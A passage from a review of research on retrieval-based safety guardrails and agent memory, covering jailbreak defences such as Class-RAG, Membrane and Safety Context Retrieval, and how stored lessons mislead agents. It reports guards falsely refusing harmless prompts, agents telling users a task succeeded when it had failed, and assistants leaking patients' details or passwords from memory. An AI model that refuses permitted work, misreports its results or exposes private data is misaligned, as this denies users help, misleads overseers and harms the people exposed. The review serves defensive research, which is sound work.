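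Adding a case should also have a narrower effect than retraining, because the case affects a decision only when the metric retrieves it. In *MEMBRANE*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches using Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as the guard. They measured false refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Fine-tuning the model on disguised harmful requests and harmless counterparts raised its false refusal rate from 16% to an average of 27% or 53%, depending on which attacks were in the training data. Giving the same model a case library instead lowered the rate to 9%. Fine-tuning did better on kinds of attack missing from its training data, letting through 0.9% of harmful requests on average, while the retrieval system let through 12.7% even though it could add cases as the attacks arrived.

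### Class-RAG

Meta's researchers tested Class-RAG on prompts for image generators. Its library held 7,050 prompts, about half of them safe and half unsafe, each with a short explanation from a larger language model. The researchers chose these prompts by grouping the training prompts for each concept into clusters and keeping the most central prompt in each cluster.

For a new prompt, an encoder called DRAGON finds the two nearest safe cases and the two nearest unsafe ones by Euclidean distance. A fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model then uses the prompt and all four cases to estimate the probability that the prompt is unsafe. Because the search always returns two cases of each type, it includes safe cases even when many unsafe ones are closer to the prompt.

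Chen, Shen and colleagues scored the system by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe, and the score averages precision across thresholds that catch increasing shares of the unsafe prompts. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores roughly the share of unsafe prompts in the test.

They also swapped the encoder for WPIE, a small one that Meta had trained on moderation data. This makes the study one of the few direct tests of a guardrail's metric. Every version based on Llama 3 scored 1.000 on unaltered prompts, so the differences in the averages below come from prompts with typos, split words and similar changes.

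| Classifier | In-distribution test | OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no retrieval | 0.908 | 0.915 |
| Class-RAG with DRAGON | 0.938 | 0.920 |
| Class-RAG with WPIE | 0.912 | 0.901 |

On the OOD test, retrieval with WPIE did slightly worse than no retrieval. WPIE, an encoder trained for moderation, was not the better choice here, but it is also a small model, so its training may not be the reason.

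The contents of the library made a much bigger difference than the encoder. On another collection of prompts, I2P++, Class-RAG scored only 0.229 with its original library. After the researchers added 1,691 cases from a separate part of the same collection and a second one, it scored 0.791 without any retraining. Averaged over unaltered and altered prompts, the score rose steadily as the library grew:

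| Cases added | Average score on I2P++ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.235 |
| 212 | 0.501 |
| 425 | 0.554 |
| 850 | 0.577 |
| 1,691 | 0.677 |

The first 212 cases account for 60% of the total gain. They were again cluster centers, so they covered the collection more evenly than 212 random cases might have.

However, I2P++ makes retrieval look easier than it would be in practice. All its unsafe prompts come from one dataset, and all its safe ones are captions from a collection of ordinary photographs. An encoder could therefore find cases with the right verdict by matching caption style, without detecting harm. The gain on the second collection, from 0.917 to 0.985, was much smaller because the original library already worked well there.

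Poorly matched cases also seem to be worse than none. On I2P++, the classifier averaged 0.303 with no cases in its prompt and 0.235 with four cases from the original library. On the second collection, the score also fell, from 0.932 with no cases to 0.914 with poorly matched ones. The model had learned to rely on the cases it received, which may explain the lower scores.

Another experiment measured how much the model relies on the stored verdicts. The researchers swapped every "safe" and "unsafe" label in the original library and removed the explanations. The classifier called 99.5% of safe prompts unsafe, but only 12.3% of unsafe prompts safe. The researchers attribute the difference to Llama 3's own safety training, which made it resistant to labels that call harmful content safe. Retrieving the wrong case would therefore tend to cause a false refusal if that case is labelled unsafe, but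 would often have little effect if it is labelled safe.

### Retrieving reasons and refusals

A past case can also include the reasoning behind its verdict. Yang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions*, designed an image filter for users who each have their own policies and few examples of what those policies forbid. Because all the policies together may not fit in a model's prompt, the filter retrieves "precedents", the reasoning processes for earlier images similar to the new one. A critique-and-revise step improves the reasoning before the system stores it. The researchers report that the filter outperforms earlier methods, with few examples and with full datasets, and generalizes better to new policies.

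Stored reasoning could make a misleading match easier to spot. When the record of a past approval contains only "allow", the model has to guess which features justified it. If the record also includes the reason, such as that nothing else depended on the deleted table, the model can check whether that is true of the new request.

Safety Context Retrieval is simpler and stores only refusals. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) built a library of 50,000 harmful requests, each paired with a safe response. An encoder, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, finds the stored requests most similar to a new one, and the system adds them and their refusals to the chatbot's prompt as examples. The system has no separate guard model, but the encoder takes up almost as much memory as the chatbot.

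The researchers simulated three new ways of disguising harmful requests and added examples of each to the library. For two of them, 8 to 16 examples were enough for nearly all of the top four results to come from the right attack, even among 50,000 other cases. Accuracy was lower for the third, which translates requests into another language, partly because the library already contained some multilingual prompts.

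With 100 examples of each attack in the library, the average success rate of an attack called Skeleton Key across three small chatbots fell from 53% to 20%. The rates for the other two attacks fell from 13% to 0% and from 58% to 10%. When the chatbots instead received fixed examples of a different attack, Skeleton Key still succeeded 43% of the time. Retrieving examples of the right attack therefore appears to help beyond reminding the chatbots to refuse.

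Surface similarity is useful for this job because attackers often reuse a template and change only the harmful request inside it, so the repeated wording identifies the attack. But a harmless request with similar wording could be wrongly refused, because every case in this library ends in a refusal.

Chen, Wei and colleagues checked for side effects on coding, mathematics and general knowledge tests, and found little change on average. These tests contain few requests that resemble attacks, so they can't show how often the system refuses harmless requests that look like attacks.

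### Changing which cases the model sees

The clearest way to test a metric is to keep the model and the library fixed and change which cases the model receives. *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) did this with a guardrail that turns written rules into code and runs it. One set of rules determines which hospital databases a physician, nurse or administrator can open. The other restricts a web agent, for example by forbidding it to rent a car for someone without a driver's license.

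GuardAgent's language model receives worked examples from earlier checks. The system chooses them by Levenshtein distance, which is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. This measures only surface similarity, so "allow" and "disallow" are just three edits apart despite their opposite meanings.

When the researchers reversed the ranking and gave GPT-4 the least similar examples, its accuracy fell from 98.7% to 98.1% on the hospital rules and from 90% to 84% on the web rules. The first drop is two more errors in 316 checks. The second would be 12 more errors in 200, but that conflicts with other figures they report for the same test. According to those figures, GuardAgent caught 79 of 100 violations instead of 80 and raised no false alarms in either condition, which implies an accuracy of 89.5%, or one more error.

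The effect of similarity was therefore small on the hospital rules and uncertain on the web rules. GuardAgent's prompt always includes the full rules, so the retrieved examples mainly show how to apply them. The similarity metric has less influence when the model doesn't depend on retrieved cases for its verdict.

Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect in AgentAuditor, a system without written rules for each situation. It reviews records of an agent's actions and judges whether the agent behaved safely. Before a record is stored, a language model extracts three features from it: the scenario, the type of risk and the agent's mode of behavior. An encoder then embeds the full record and each feature separately.

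Retrieval takes two steps:

1. Cosine similarity between full records selects the eight closest cases.
2. The system scores each of the eight by w₁cos(scenario) + w₂cos(risk) + w₃cos(behavior), where each term compares that feature of the new record with the stored one. The best three cases go to the model, along with the reasoning behind their verdicts.

For the server agent, the second step could favor lesson B because both situations involve the risk of removing something others depend on. For that to happen, the first step would have to shortlist lesson B based on its overall meaning, and the language model would have to identify the risk in the new record.

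Luo and colleagues used R-Judge, a benchmark of agent records, to test several variations with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as the judge. The library held just 24 labeled cases from the benchmark, and they left those cases out of the test.

| Cases shown to the judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
| The whole library, with reasoning | 72.0% |
| Three random cases, with reasoning | 82.8% |
| Three most similar cases, without reasoning | 83.3% |
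| Three most similar cases without using key features, with reasoning | 94.1% |
| Three most similar cases using key features, with reasoning | 96.1% |

Choosing similar cases instead of random ones raised accuracy by 13 points. Most of that gain came from matching cases by overall meaning, since matching by key features added only two points. Similar cases without their reasoning were hardly better than random cases with it, which supports storing the reasoning, as Yang, Tran and colleagues did.

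Showing the model the whole library of cases lowered its accuracy by nine points compared with showing it none, even though the library contained all the relevant ones. Retrieval can help by leaving cases out, so a model may still need a similarity metric even when the whole library fits in its prompt.

The choice of which cases to store also mattered, because a good metric can't make up for a library that covers the situations badly. The full system fills its library by clustering the records and keeping a central one from each cluster. Without clustering, accuracy fell to 73.6%, even though the system still used similar cases, key features and reasoning.

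Luo and colleagues also found that an encoder with about ten times as many parameters improved accuracy only slightly when both encoders produced 512-dimensional embeddings. Changing the number of dimensions had a larger effect. The limit on possible shortlists is unlikely to explain that effect, because by Weller and colleagues' formula, retrieving any 3 of 24 cases takes at least 4 dimensions when γ = 0.1. Longer embeddings may just preserve more detail about each record.

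These results probably overstate how much a guardrail would gain from retrieving past decisions. The library and the test cases came from the same benchmark, so close matches were more likely than in ordinary use. AgentAuditor also works from a record of what the agent did, and often of what happened next. A guardrail that must decide whether to allow a deletion before it happens has much less information to compare with past cases.

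### Membrane's paired cases

Choi and colleagues designed Membrane to address a weakness of libraries like the one in Safety Context Retrieval. If a library contains only attacks and refusals, a harmless request that resembles an attack has no harmless case to match. Adding more attacks can make this worse, because more harmless requests will then have a refusal nearby.

Membrane stores its lessons in cells, each of which pairs a condition for blocking with a description of similar requests that the guard should allow. Using a cell about persuasion, for example, the guard might block requests that use a research or fictional setting to get operational details about weapons, but allow requests to brainstorm defensive safety protocols, even though the vocabulary is similar.

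A cell for the server agent could combine both of its lessons. It would block the agent from removing a resource that another service still uses, and allow it to remove one that nothing depends on. If the metric retrieves this cell, the guard receives both conditions and can check which one holds.

Each cell has up to three parts:

- An attack profile records the strategy, the requested action and the intended harm. The strategy comes from eight families, such as persuasion, role-play and encoding, with an extra category for anything else.
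- The decision criteria give the paired conditions for blocking and allowing.
- For agents that use tools, a further part describes the type of action in general terms and states when it is safe.

Choi and colleagues call this indexing by mechanism instead of topic. A user can disguise a request about chemicals or financial fraud as academic research, and a single cell about that strategy should cover both. Membrane's pairs show where a verdict changes, as the question variants in Case Repositories do, but its cells describe general conditions and don't preserve the original requests.

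The system learns a cell by comparing its decisions on a harmful request and a harmless counterpart. One language model decides whether to create, update or delete a cell, or do nothing, and another writes its text. Ordinary code then rejects entries that have the wrong format, would exceed the limit of 200 cells or lie within a cosine distance of 0.15 of an existing cell. If the guard wrongly refused the harmless request, the system can broaden an existing cell's exemption instead of adding another rule.

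When a new request arrives, Membrane embeds it and ranks the cells by cosine similarity. It takes the top 15, three times as many as it is set to use. A reranker then labels each cell "applies", "maybe" or "does not apply", and normally discards the last group. The guard makes its decision with the remaining cells in its prompt. The metric has the most influence when the reranker finds no cell that clearly applies, because the system then falls back on the nearest cells by cosine similarity.

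Only the stored cells are indexed by mechanism. Each cell's embedding includes its strategy and criteria, but the system embeds the new request as written, so the request's topic can still dominate its embedding. The system does not rewrite "delete the staging database" as "remove a possibly shared resource" before the search.

Choi and colleagues tested how well cells generalize by building a library from one attack and using it against others. They measured the results by F1, here the harmonic mean of the share of harmful requests blocked and the share of harmless ones allowed. On chatbot requests, F1 averaged 92.8% when the library was built from the same attack and 80.8% when it was built from a different one. On agent tasks, the averages were 79.0% and 69.5%.

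The chatbot result is good evidence that cells from one attack help with others, since the same guard averaged only 60.5% in a different test without a library. The agent result gives no sign of this, because the guard alone averaged 71.5%. That comparison is rough, though, because the 71.5% also includes undisguised requests, which are easier.

### False refusals

The main test of Membrane's pairs used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks and harmless counterparts. Membrane refused 7–14% of the harmless tasks, depending on the attack that disguised the harmful ones. Two other guardrails with adaptive memories, AGrail and GuardAgent, refused 28–53%. Choi and colleagues used a version of the benchmark that assesses the model's output describing what it would do, so no actions were carried out.

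Membrane also let through fewer harmful tasks than AGrail under all six attacks. The comparison with GuardAgent is less clear. On the three hardest attacks, Membrane let through 43–53% of harmful tasks, while GuardAgent let through 11–36%. GuardAgent was also designed to enforce specific rules, such as who can open a database, rather than recognize harmful requests in general.

The low rate of false refusals depended heavily on the model. The 7–14% range is for Qwen3-8B. When Choi and colleagues repeated the test with four other models, Membrane refused 11–48% of harmless tasks. The larger Qwen3-32B refused 35–48% with Membrane and none without a guardrail. A library and metric that work with one model may not produce the same balance with another.

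The researchers added the parts of the system one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The table shows the percentages of harmful requests let through and of harmless requests refused, averaged over undisguised requests and the six attacks.

| System | Chatbot, harmful let through | Chatbot, harmless refused | Agent, harmful let through | Agent, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard with no library | 52.8 | 4.3 | 36.2 | 14.3 |
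| Plus raw past requests and verdicts | 42.4 | 1.9 | 30.3 | 12.7 |
| Cells with blocking conditions only | 15.5 | 13.7 | 18.7 | 27.3 |
| Plus fields for both conditions | 13.7 | 12.2 | 20.8 | 29.3 |
| Plus learning from harmless counterparts | 13.2 | 3.7 | 22.3 | 13.2 |
| Plus reranker | 11.2 | 3.9 | 21.7 | 14.0 |

Replacing raw requests with general blocking conditions stopped many more attacks but sharply increased false refusals. Adding a field for exemptions did little to reduce these refusals until the system also had harmless counterparts to fill it from. False refusals then fell by more than half on both tests, while the number of attacks let through changed little.

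However, the harmless requests in the chatbot test were easy to recognize as harmless. The researchers had generated them, and three people rated a sample of 100 at an average of 1.23 out of 5 for how harmful they looked. RAD, a rival memory system without paired exemptions, refused only 3–4% of the harmless requests, because a library of attacks causes few false refusals when harmless requests look nothing like attacks.

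Choi and colleagues therefore used two outside collections of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard. XSTest also includes plainly harmful prompts, which show whether a guardrail avoids false refusals only by being permissive.

| Guardrail | XSTest, harmless refused | OR-Bench-Hard, harmless refused | XSTest, harmful blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no library | 16.0% | 56.9% | 89.5% |
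| Membrane | 9.1% | 33.5% | 89.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2.8% | 18.7% | 82.0% |
| WildGuard | 1.2% | 73.9% | 91.0% |
| GuardReasoner | 5.6% | 72.2% | 96.5% |

The first two rows use the same guard, so the difference between them comes from the library. Adding the library cut false refusals by more than 40% on both collections without letting through more harmful prompts. But no guardrail was best on every measure. Llama Guard 3, a fine-tuned classifier with no case library, made fewer false refusals than Membrane on both collections but blocked fewer harmful prompts. Membrane still refused a third of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, which would be far too many for most products whose users often write such prompts.

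Letting the library grow during use involved a similar tradeoff. In one test, the system faced a persuasion-based attack that was new to it and added cells as the agent tasks arrived. The share of harmful tasks it let through fell from 74% to 35%, but the share of harmless tasks it refused rose from 5% to 17%. Attackers can also try to poison a writable library, a risk Choi and colleagues tested separately.

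### How much a reranker helps

Membrane's reranker added little, although reranking should be most useful when a metric retrieves cases for superficial reasons. In the step-by-step test, the reranker raised F1 by 1.0 point on chatbot requests and 0.1 on agent tasks. When parts were removed one at a time from the complete system, removing the reranker lowered F1 by 1.7 and 3.6 points, respectively. The reranker also increased the average time per chatbot request from 2.3 to 12.9 seconds.

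The gain may be small for two reasons. The guard processes the retrieved cells alongside the request, so it can disregard an irrelevant one without a reranker. The paired conditions also make a bad match less dangerous, because the cell describes when to allow a similar request. A reranker might help more in a system like Class-RAG, whose model almost always followed the stored "unsafe" labels.

Even harmless text can change a guard's decision. *RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding harmless documents to the context of five guard models changed about 11% of verdicts on users' requests and 8% of verdicts on models' responses. The documents were background text rather than past cases, but the result suggests that filtering out irrelevant text can be worthwhile even when it contains no verdict for the guard to copy.

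### Training on cases instead of retrieving them

A model can also learn from past cases during training instead of searching for them later. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes case-augmented deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety from simple rules and illustrative cases. The study found that long lists of detailed rules made models less helpful without making them consistently safer, while training on cases produced safety behavior that generalized better.

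This removes the choice of encoder, distance and threshold, but the model must still treat a new request as more like some cases than others, and that comparison is now implicit in its weights. If the server agent had learned both lessons this way and then deleted the staging database, an engineer couldn't look up which lesson it had applied or correct the mistake by editing one case. The engineer would have to retrain the model, causing the delay that retrieval was meant to avoid.

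## Experiments with agents that retrieve their own lessons

After finishing a task, many agents write a record of what they did or a short lesson from it. Often nobody reads the lesson before the agent reuses it.

The search can miss a lesson the agent needs or return one that doesn't fit the new task. The server agent makes the first error if it never retrieves lesson B, and the second if it follows lesson A. Retrieving more cases makes a miss less likely but gives the agent more bad matches to follow.

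### Lessons that the search misses

Suppose a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and weeks later asks the same assistant for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, so the allergy should change the answer, but the two messages share no words or topic. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces InMind, a benchmark built from 125 pairs like this. In another pair, the user follows halal dietary rules and later asks about a medicine whose capsule may contain animal gelatin.

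The benchmark tests the "retrieval hypothesis", the assumption that if an agent needs a memory to answer a query, a relevance score computed from the query can find that memory. A system could make this trivially true by running a full language model over every stored memory for every query, but that would be too slow for a large library, so the hypothesis is limited to efficient similarity scores. It then holds for "What am I allergic to?" but looks doubtful for a query about macarons, because only the language model has the information about what macarons contain, and the search has to choose memories before the model sees any of them.

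A wrong answer could have three causes, and InMind has a check for each:

- A direct question about the fact shows whether the system stored it.
- A control puts the fact and the indirect request in front of the model together, which shows whether the model knows the connection.
- A separate judge checks whether the fact was in the context that the system gathered for the indirect request.

The researchers inserted each fact in the middle of a long conversation and ran 38 more sessions before asking any questions. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, wrote all the answers. The table shows how often each setup succeeded.

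| Setup | Direct question | Fact reached the model | Indirect request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact placed in the prompt | – | 100% | 84.0% |
| Six memory systems, MiniLM encoder | 76.0–99.2% | 0.8–5.6% | 3.2–8.8% |
| Six memory systems, text-embedding-3-large | 76.8–100% | 2.4–12.0% | 5.6–14.4% |
| Plain embedding search, text-embedding-3-large | 97.6% | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Short profile always in view | 98.4% | – | 68.8% |

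The systems had stored most of the facts, and the model could usually apply a fact that it saw, so most failures happened in the search. Even the low scores on the right may overstate how well the systems worked. With plain MiniLM search, the fact reached the model in only one of the 125 tasks, yet 12 answers passed, so some answers evidently included a suitable warning by luck or general caution.

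The larger encoder, which produces eight times as many numbers per text, raised the share of facts reaching the model in all six systems. Li, Du and colleagues suggest that it had learned some of the connections during training, so that it places grapefruit, for example, a little closer to the drugs it interacts with. This fits the theory that similarity scores measure how often things occur together. If that theory is right, the larger encoder would still miss connections that people rarely write down.

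More searching didn't help much either. One of the six systems, A-RAG, plans its own searches and can take up to 15 steps, but it answered only 4.8% or 7.2% of the indirect requests correctly, depending on the encoder. All its searches start from the request. If a cat owner asks about lilies, which are poisonous to cats, a search for "what could make lilies dangerous to this user?" doesn't resemble a note about a cat. The agent would have to think of cats and search for them, then do the same for everything else that lilies might harm. A more capable model might guess more of these connections, but InMind hasn't yet tested this.

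The last row of the table shows a setup without search. After each session, GPT-5-mini rewrote a text file of at most 200 lines about the user, and the whole file went into every prompt. This closed most of the gap. MemoryOS, one of the six systems, also keeps a profile in the prompt, but it reached only 14.4% because that profile rarely contained the necessary fact.

### How often search is enough

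InMind can't show how often retrieval fails in ordinary use, because its designers selected tasks in which the request and the relevant fact have low similarity. They generated 1,000 candidate pairs and discarded the 700 in which keyword search or MiniLM scored the fact as an obvious match for the request. Further checks left 113, and experts wrote 12 more. The poor results for keyword search and MiniLM are therefore partly due to how the tasks were selected. The results for text-embedding-3-large are better evidence, since that model wasn't used in the selection.

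The benchmark also doesn't penalize needless warnings, so an assistant that warned every user about every risk could score well. GPT-5-mini both wrote and judged the answers, though this is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 70 percentage points.

Similarity search works well when the request and the memory share words or names. *Jetriever* (2026) cites a system that searches unprocessed dialogue with embeddings and a reranker and beat more structured memory systems in six of seven settings. Most memory benchmarks consist of questions that share words or names with the relevant memory, so a good score on them is little evidence that a system can handle the macaron example.

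Even on such benchmarks, systems often fail to retrieve enough evidence. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorted the results from four of them. In 47% to 66% of all cases, the system neither retrieved enough evidence nor answered correctly. In only 6% to 14%, it retrieved enough evidence but still answered wrongly. However, in most of these tasks a retrieved memory is supposed to help, so the system has few chances to misuse one.

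Similarity can be a poor guide to which memories will help an agent in the middle of a task. *MemCredit* (2026) measured how much memories improved an agent's decisions and found essentially no overall association with semantic relevance. Memories helped mostly after something had gone wrong, with an average benefit of 0.176 in failure states and 0.029 elsewhere. In one comparison, agents completed 72% of tasks with ordinary embedding search, 76% when the search took the current state into account, and 84% when it ranked memories by estimated usefulness. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* also recommends considering what uncertainty is blocking the next decision, not only searching for similar wording.

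Such a ranking needs records of which memories helped in the past. New lessons and lessons about rare disasters have no such records.

### Copying the nearest case

When the search does return a close match, agents tend to copy it. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that retrieve similar past tasks and their stored outputs. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on networked devices. The more closely the retrieved task resembled the new one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. Most of their experiments used GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, and they found the same pattern with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

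The correlation doesn't prove that the agents were copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. Stronger evidence comes from varying what goes into the library. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed correctly.

| What the library gained after each task | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
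| Every result | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Results that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Results that matched the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing every result made the libraries at least ten times larger, which gave the search more close matches. Two of the three agents did clearly worse than they had with the small original library, because many of the close matches contained errors. Better matching can therefore make an agent less reliable when nobody has checked the library.

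Errors can also spread, because if an agent copies a bad result and stores its own version, later searches can find both. In the driving task, the researchers kept the retrieved examples the same but replaced the agent's stored paths with correct ones. The agent immediately did better. When the library accepted every result, the gap between the original agent and this error-free version grew over time.

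Some stored records were similar to many new tasks but rarely helped. Xiong and colleagues therefore tried deleting a record after several retrievals if the tasks that used it had gone badly on average. This raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% when they judged results against known answers, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model judged the results. A record's history can therefore make up for a misleading similarity score only if the outcomes are judged reliably, and agents in use seldom have known answers to check against.

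### What happens when someone fixes a wrong lesson

An agent can also draw the wrong lesson from a failure. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline service agent that tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the rules prohibit. After the payment fails, the agent may conclude that it did the steps in the wrong order and store advice to retry the prohibited payment with the steps reordered.

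To measure the effect of wrong lessons, the researchers chose new retail tasks for which the ordinary search returned a lesson that people had confirmed to be wrong. They ran the tasks with that lesson left in place, removed, or corrected, and kept the other retrieved lessons the same. The agent used MiniMax-M2.1, a model from December 2025. Annotators checked whether the agent repeated the error, without knowing which version they were judging.

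| Retrieved lesson | Runs | Error repeated | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left in place | 60 | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 60 | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 60 | 20% | 65% |

This is the most direct evidence that a retrieved lesson can cause a mistake. The lesson raised the rate of the mistake from 30% of runs to 50%. Correcting the lesson worked better than removing it, presumably because the agent then received a warning about an error it was inclined to make anyway. Rewriting a bad lesson may therefore be more useful than deleting it.

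The experiment covers only cases where the search had already returned a bad lesson, so it doesn't measure how often that happens. Zhu and colleagues also don't report how many different tasks made up the 60 runs, which makes the uncertainty hard to judge.

Retrieving more lessons helps only if the lessons are good. An agent using GLM-4.7 succeeded 78.1% of the time without any lessons. When it retrieved three lessons instead of one, its success rate rose from 86.0% to 88.6% with Zhu and colleagues' reviewed library, but fell from 82.5% to 79.3% with ReasoningBank, an earlier system that stores lessons without this review.

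### When the environment changes beneath a lesson

A lesson that was correct when an agent wrote it can be wrong by the time the agent retrieves it. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The search returned records of similar tasks that had succeeded, but some of the commands in them used an older format. Qwen2.5-14B, from 2024, completed 72.4% of tasks without records and 20.1% with these ones. The newer gpt-5.4-mini fell from 78.4% to 59.7%.

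The search had found suitable cases. When the researchers kept the retrieved records the same and rewrote only the outdated commands, in 19 of 877 lines, Qwen2.5-14B completed 82.1% of tasks without any change to the similarity metric.

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) examined changes that produce no error message. In one test, an agent schedules a meeting and correctly lists the participants in a field called "attendees". The calendar service then renames the field "guests". On the next request, the agent can see "guests" in the tool definition but writes "attendees" again. The service accepts the request, ignores the unknown field, and stores a meeting with no participants. The agent tells the user that the meeting is scheduled.

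The researchers built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail. Before the final task, an agent completed a similar task on the same version, completed one on the other version, or had no earlier task. They ran six models from 2026: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Inkling, MiniMax-M3, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Qwen3.8-Flash. The agent could always find the documentation with one search, but in some tests it was incomplete. For example, it might give priorities as 1 to 4 without specifying whether 1 or 4 is highest.

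| Documentation | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

Experience helped agents a great deal until the service changed, after which agents with experience did worse than agents without it. Agents with experience consulted the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid. When the documentation was complete, agents reported success in 347 of the 348 failed runs. Repetition lowered the success rate after a change from 46% with one earlier task to 26% with ten.

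Out-of-date experience lowered performance with every form of memory tested. The drop was 53 percentage points when the earlier task was still in the conversation, and 20 to 30 points when the agent used a memory file, retrieved notes or a saved script. A better encoder wouldn't have prevented the drop with retrieved notes, because the new request resembled the old one just as closely after the experience went out of date. The staging database example has the same problem if a production service starts reading from the database after the agent stores lesson A.

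The experiments used small artificial services with one silent change each, whereas a real service may return an error that alerts the agent. The failure is also avoidable, since Qwen3.8-Flash checked the stored result after every action and nearly always corrected its mistake.

### Harm from ordinary accumulation

Libraries built from real work mix useful cases with irrelevant ones. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent under these conditions, using programming tasks from public software projects. The researchers paired each final task with earlier tasks from the same project and had engineers check how much each earlier task would help. The agent, Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, solved the earlier tasks in order while a memory system recorded notes, and then attempted the final task.

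On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed without memory, memory raised its success rate from 35.3% to as much as 42.6%. With memory, failures became successes in 10% to 13% of comparisons and successes became failures in 5% to 10%, depending on the system and the history. Some of these changes would have happened without memory, since the agent's results vary from run to run.

Adding unrelated history increased the harm without reducing the benefit. On 50 tasks that the agent usually solved, the rate of new failures rose from 2.5% to 3.7% on average across five memory systems, and the success rate fell from 94.9% to 93.5%, slightly below the 94.0% without memory. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but new failures also rose on the harder tasks, from 7.1% to 8.0%.

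The researchers then read failures on tasks that the agent had always solved without memory, and attributed 115 of them to something it had retrieved. Most often, the agent applied an old fix to the wrong component or at the wrong stage, even after it had found the right files. In other cases, it did more than the task required, or kept following the old fix despite evidence against it. It also used lessons whose assumptions didn't hold for the current task. This last error was most common when the history contained only relevant tasks, so a human label of "relevant" didn't guarantee that a lesson would fit.

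Accumulated memories can also make an agent unsafe even when no attacker has planted any of them. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant at a medical practice that stores notes about one patient's diabetes treatment. When another patient with diabetes asks about medication, the search returns the first patient's notes because the topic matches, and the assistant includes that patient's private details in its reply.

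They measured the risk by pausing the history at regular points and giving the assistant the same 40 requests each time, with and without its memory. A violation counted only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and the unsafe content came from memory. In simulated records from a medical practice and a university office, the violation rate rose to roughly 30–50% for systems that search their whole history by meaning. The rate mostly stayed between 10% and 20% for a system that uses only recent messages.

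Shuffling the history didn't remove the trend, so the accumulated content matters more than its order. These rates don't apply to everyday use, because the researchers chose requests that had already caused at least one system to fail. Randomly chosen requests showed the same rise at lower rates. The systems differed in more than their search method, and those that retrieved summaries tended to do worse because a summary can merge facts from separate conversations.

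Memory can make agents less safe even when no similarity metric is involved. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested agents that read and write their own memory files without similarity search. They filled the files with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless notes and gave the agents routine tasks during which they could expose passwords. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4, all released between late 2025 and early 2026. Violations increased with the amount of memory in all seven combinations of model and platform. Opus 4.6 had the smallest increase and Haiku 4.5 the largest.

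### Stating when a lesson applies

One remedy is to state in each lesson when it applies. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) tests a lesson on tasks similar to the one it came from and on boundary cases, where following it would be a mistake. If the lesson helps on the similar tasks but does harm on the boundary cases, the method rewrites it with an explicit condition. Lesson A could become "deleting test tables is routine if nothing else reads from them", which would no longer justify deleting a database that production depends on.

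Stating a lesson's conditions takes little effort and is sensible, but there is less evidence for it than one would expect. Membrane's paired conditions reduced false refusals in a guardrail, where the model only had to decide whether to block a request. For agents carrying out tasks, *After the Fix* (2026) still lists the benefit of stated conditions as an open question. It proposes comparing the same lessons in three forms: unchanged, with a general reminder to check, and with specific conditions. Without the general reminder as a comparison, an improvement might only mean that the agent had become more cautious.

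A condition also has to influence the agent's action. In the calendar test, the agent had the correct field name available but used the old one.

The agent can instead judge which lessons apply in a separate step before it starts work. *Hippo* (2026) does this after an ordinary embedding search. On recorded web tasks where the library had a matching lesson, its selection rate was 75.2%, so some useful lessons still didn't reach the agent.

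### Checking lessons before and after reuse

In Zhu and colleagues' method, two models attempt each task, and a third compares their attempts and proposes lessons. A lesson enters the library only if both of the first two models approve it. This review rejected 88% of the wrong lessons and 18% of the correct ones. Building the library used 1.85 times as many tokens as having one agent reflect on its own work. The review raised success on repeated retail tasks only from 87.1% to 88.6%, though an average like this can hide a rare but serious error.

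*MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the results of such a check attached to each lesson. Its search ranks lessons by relevance, quality and whether they apply, and ranks them lower if they look outdated or conflict with others. Across four Qwen and Gemini models, this improved success on web tasks by up to 7.9 percentage points over ReasoningBank. It also did better than using the checks only once, to decide what to store. Neither method can detect that a service has silently changed, so an agent also needs to check when it acts.

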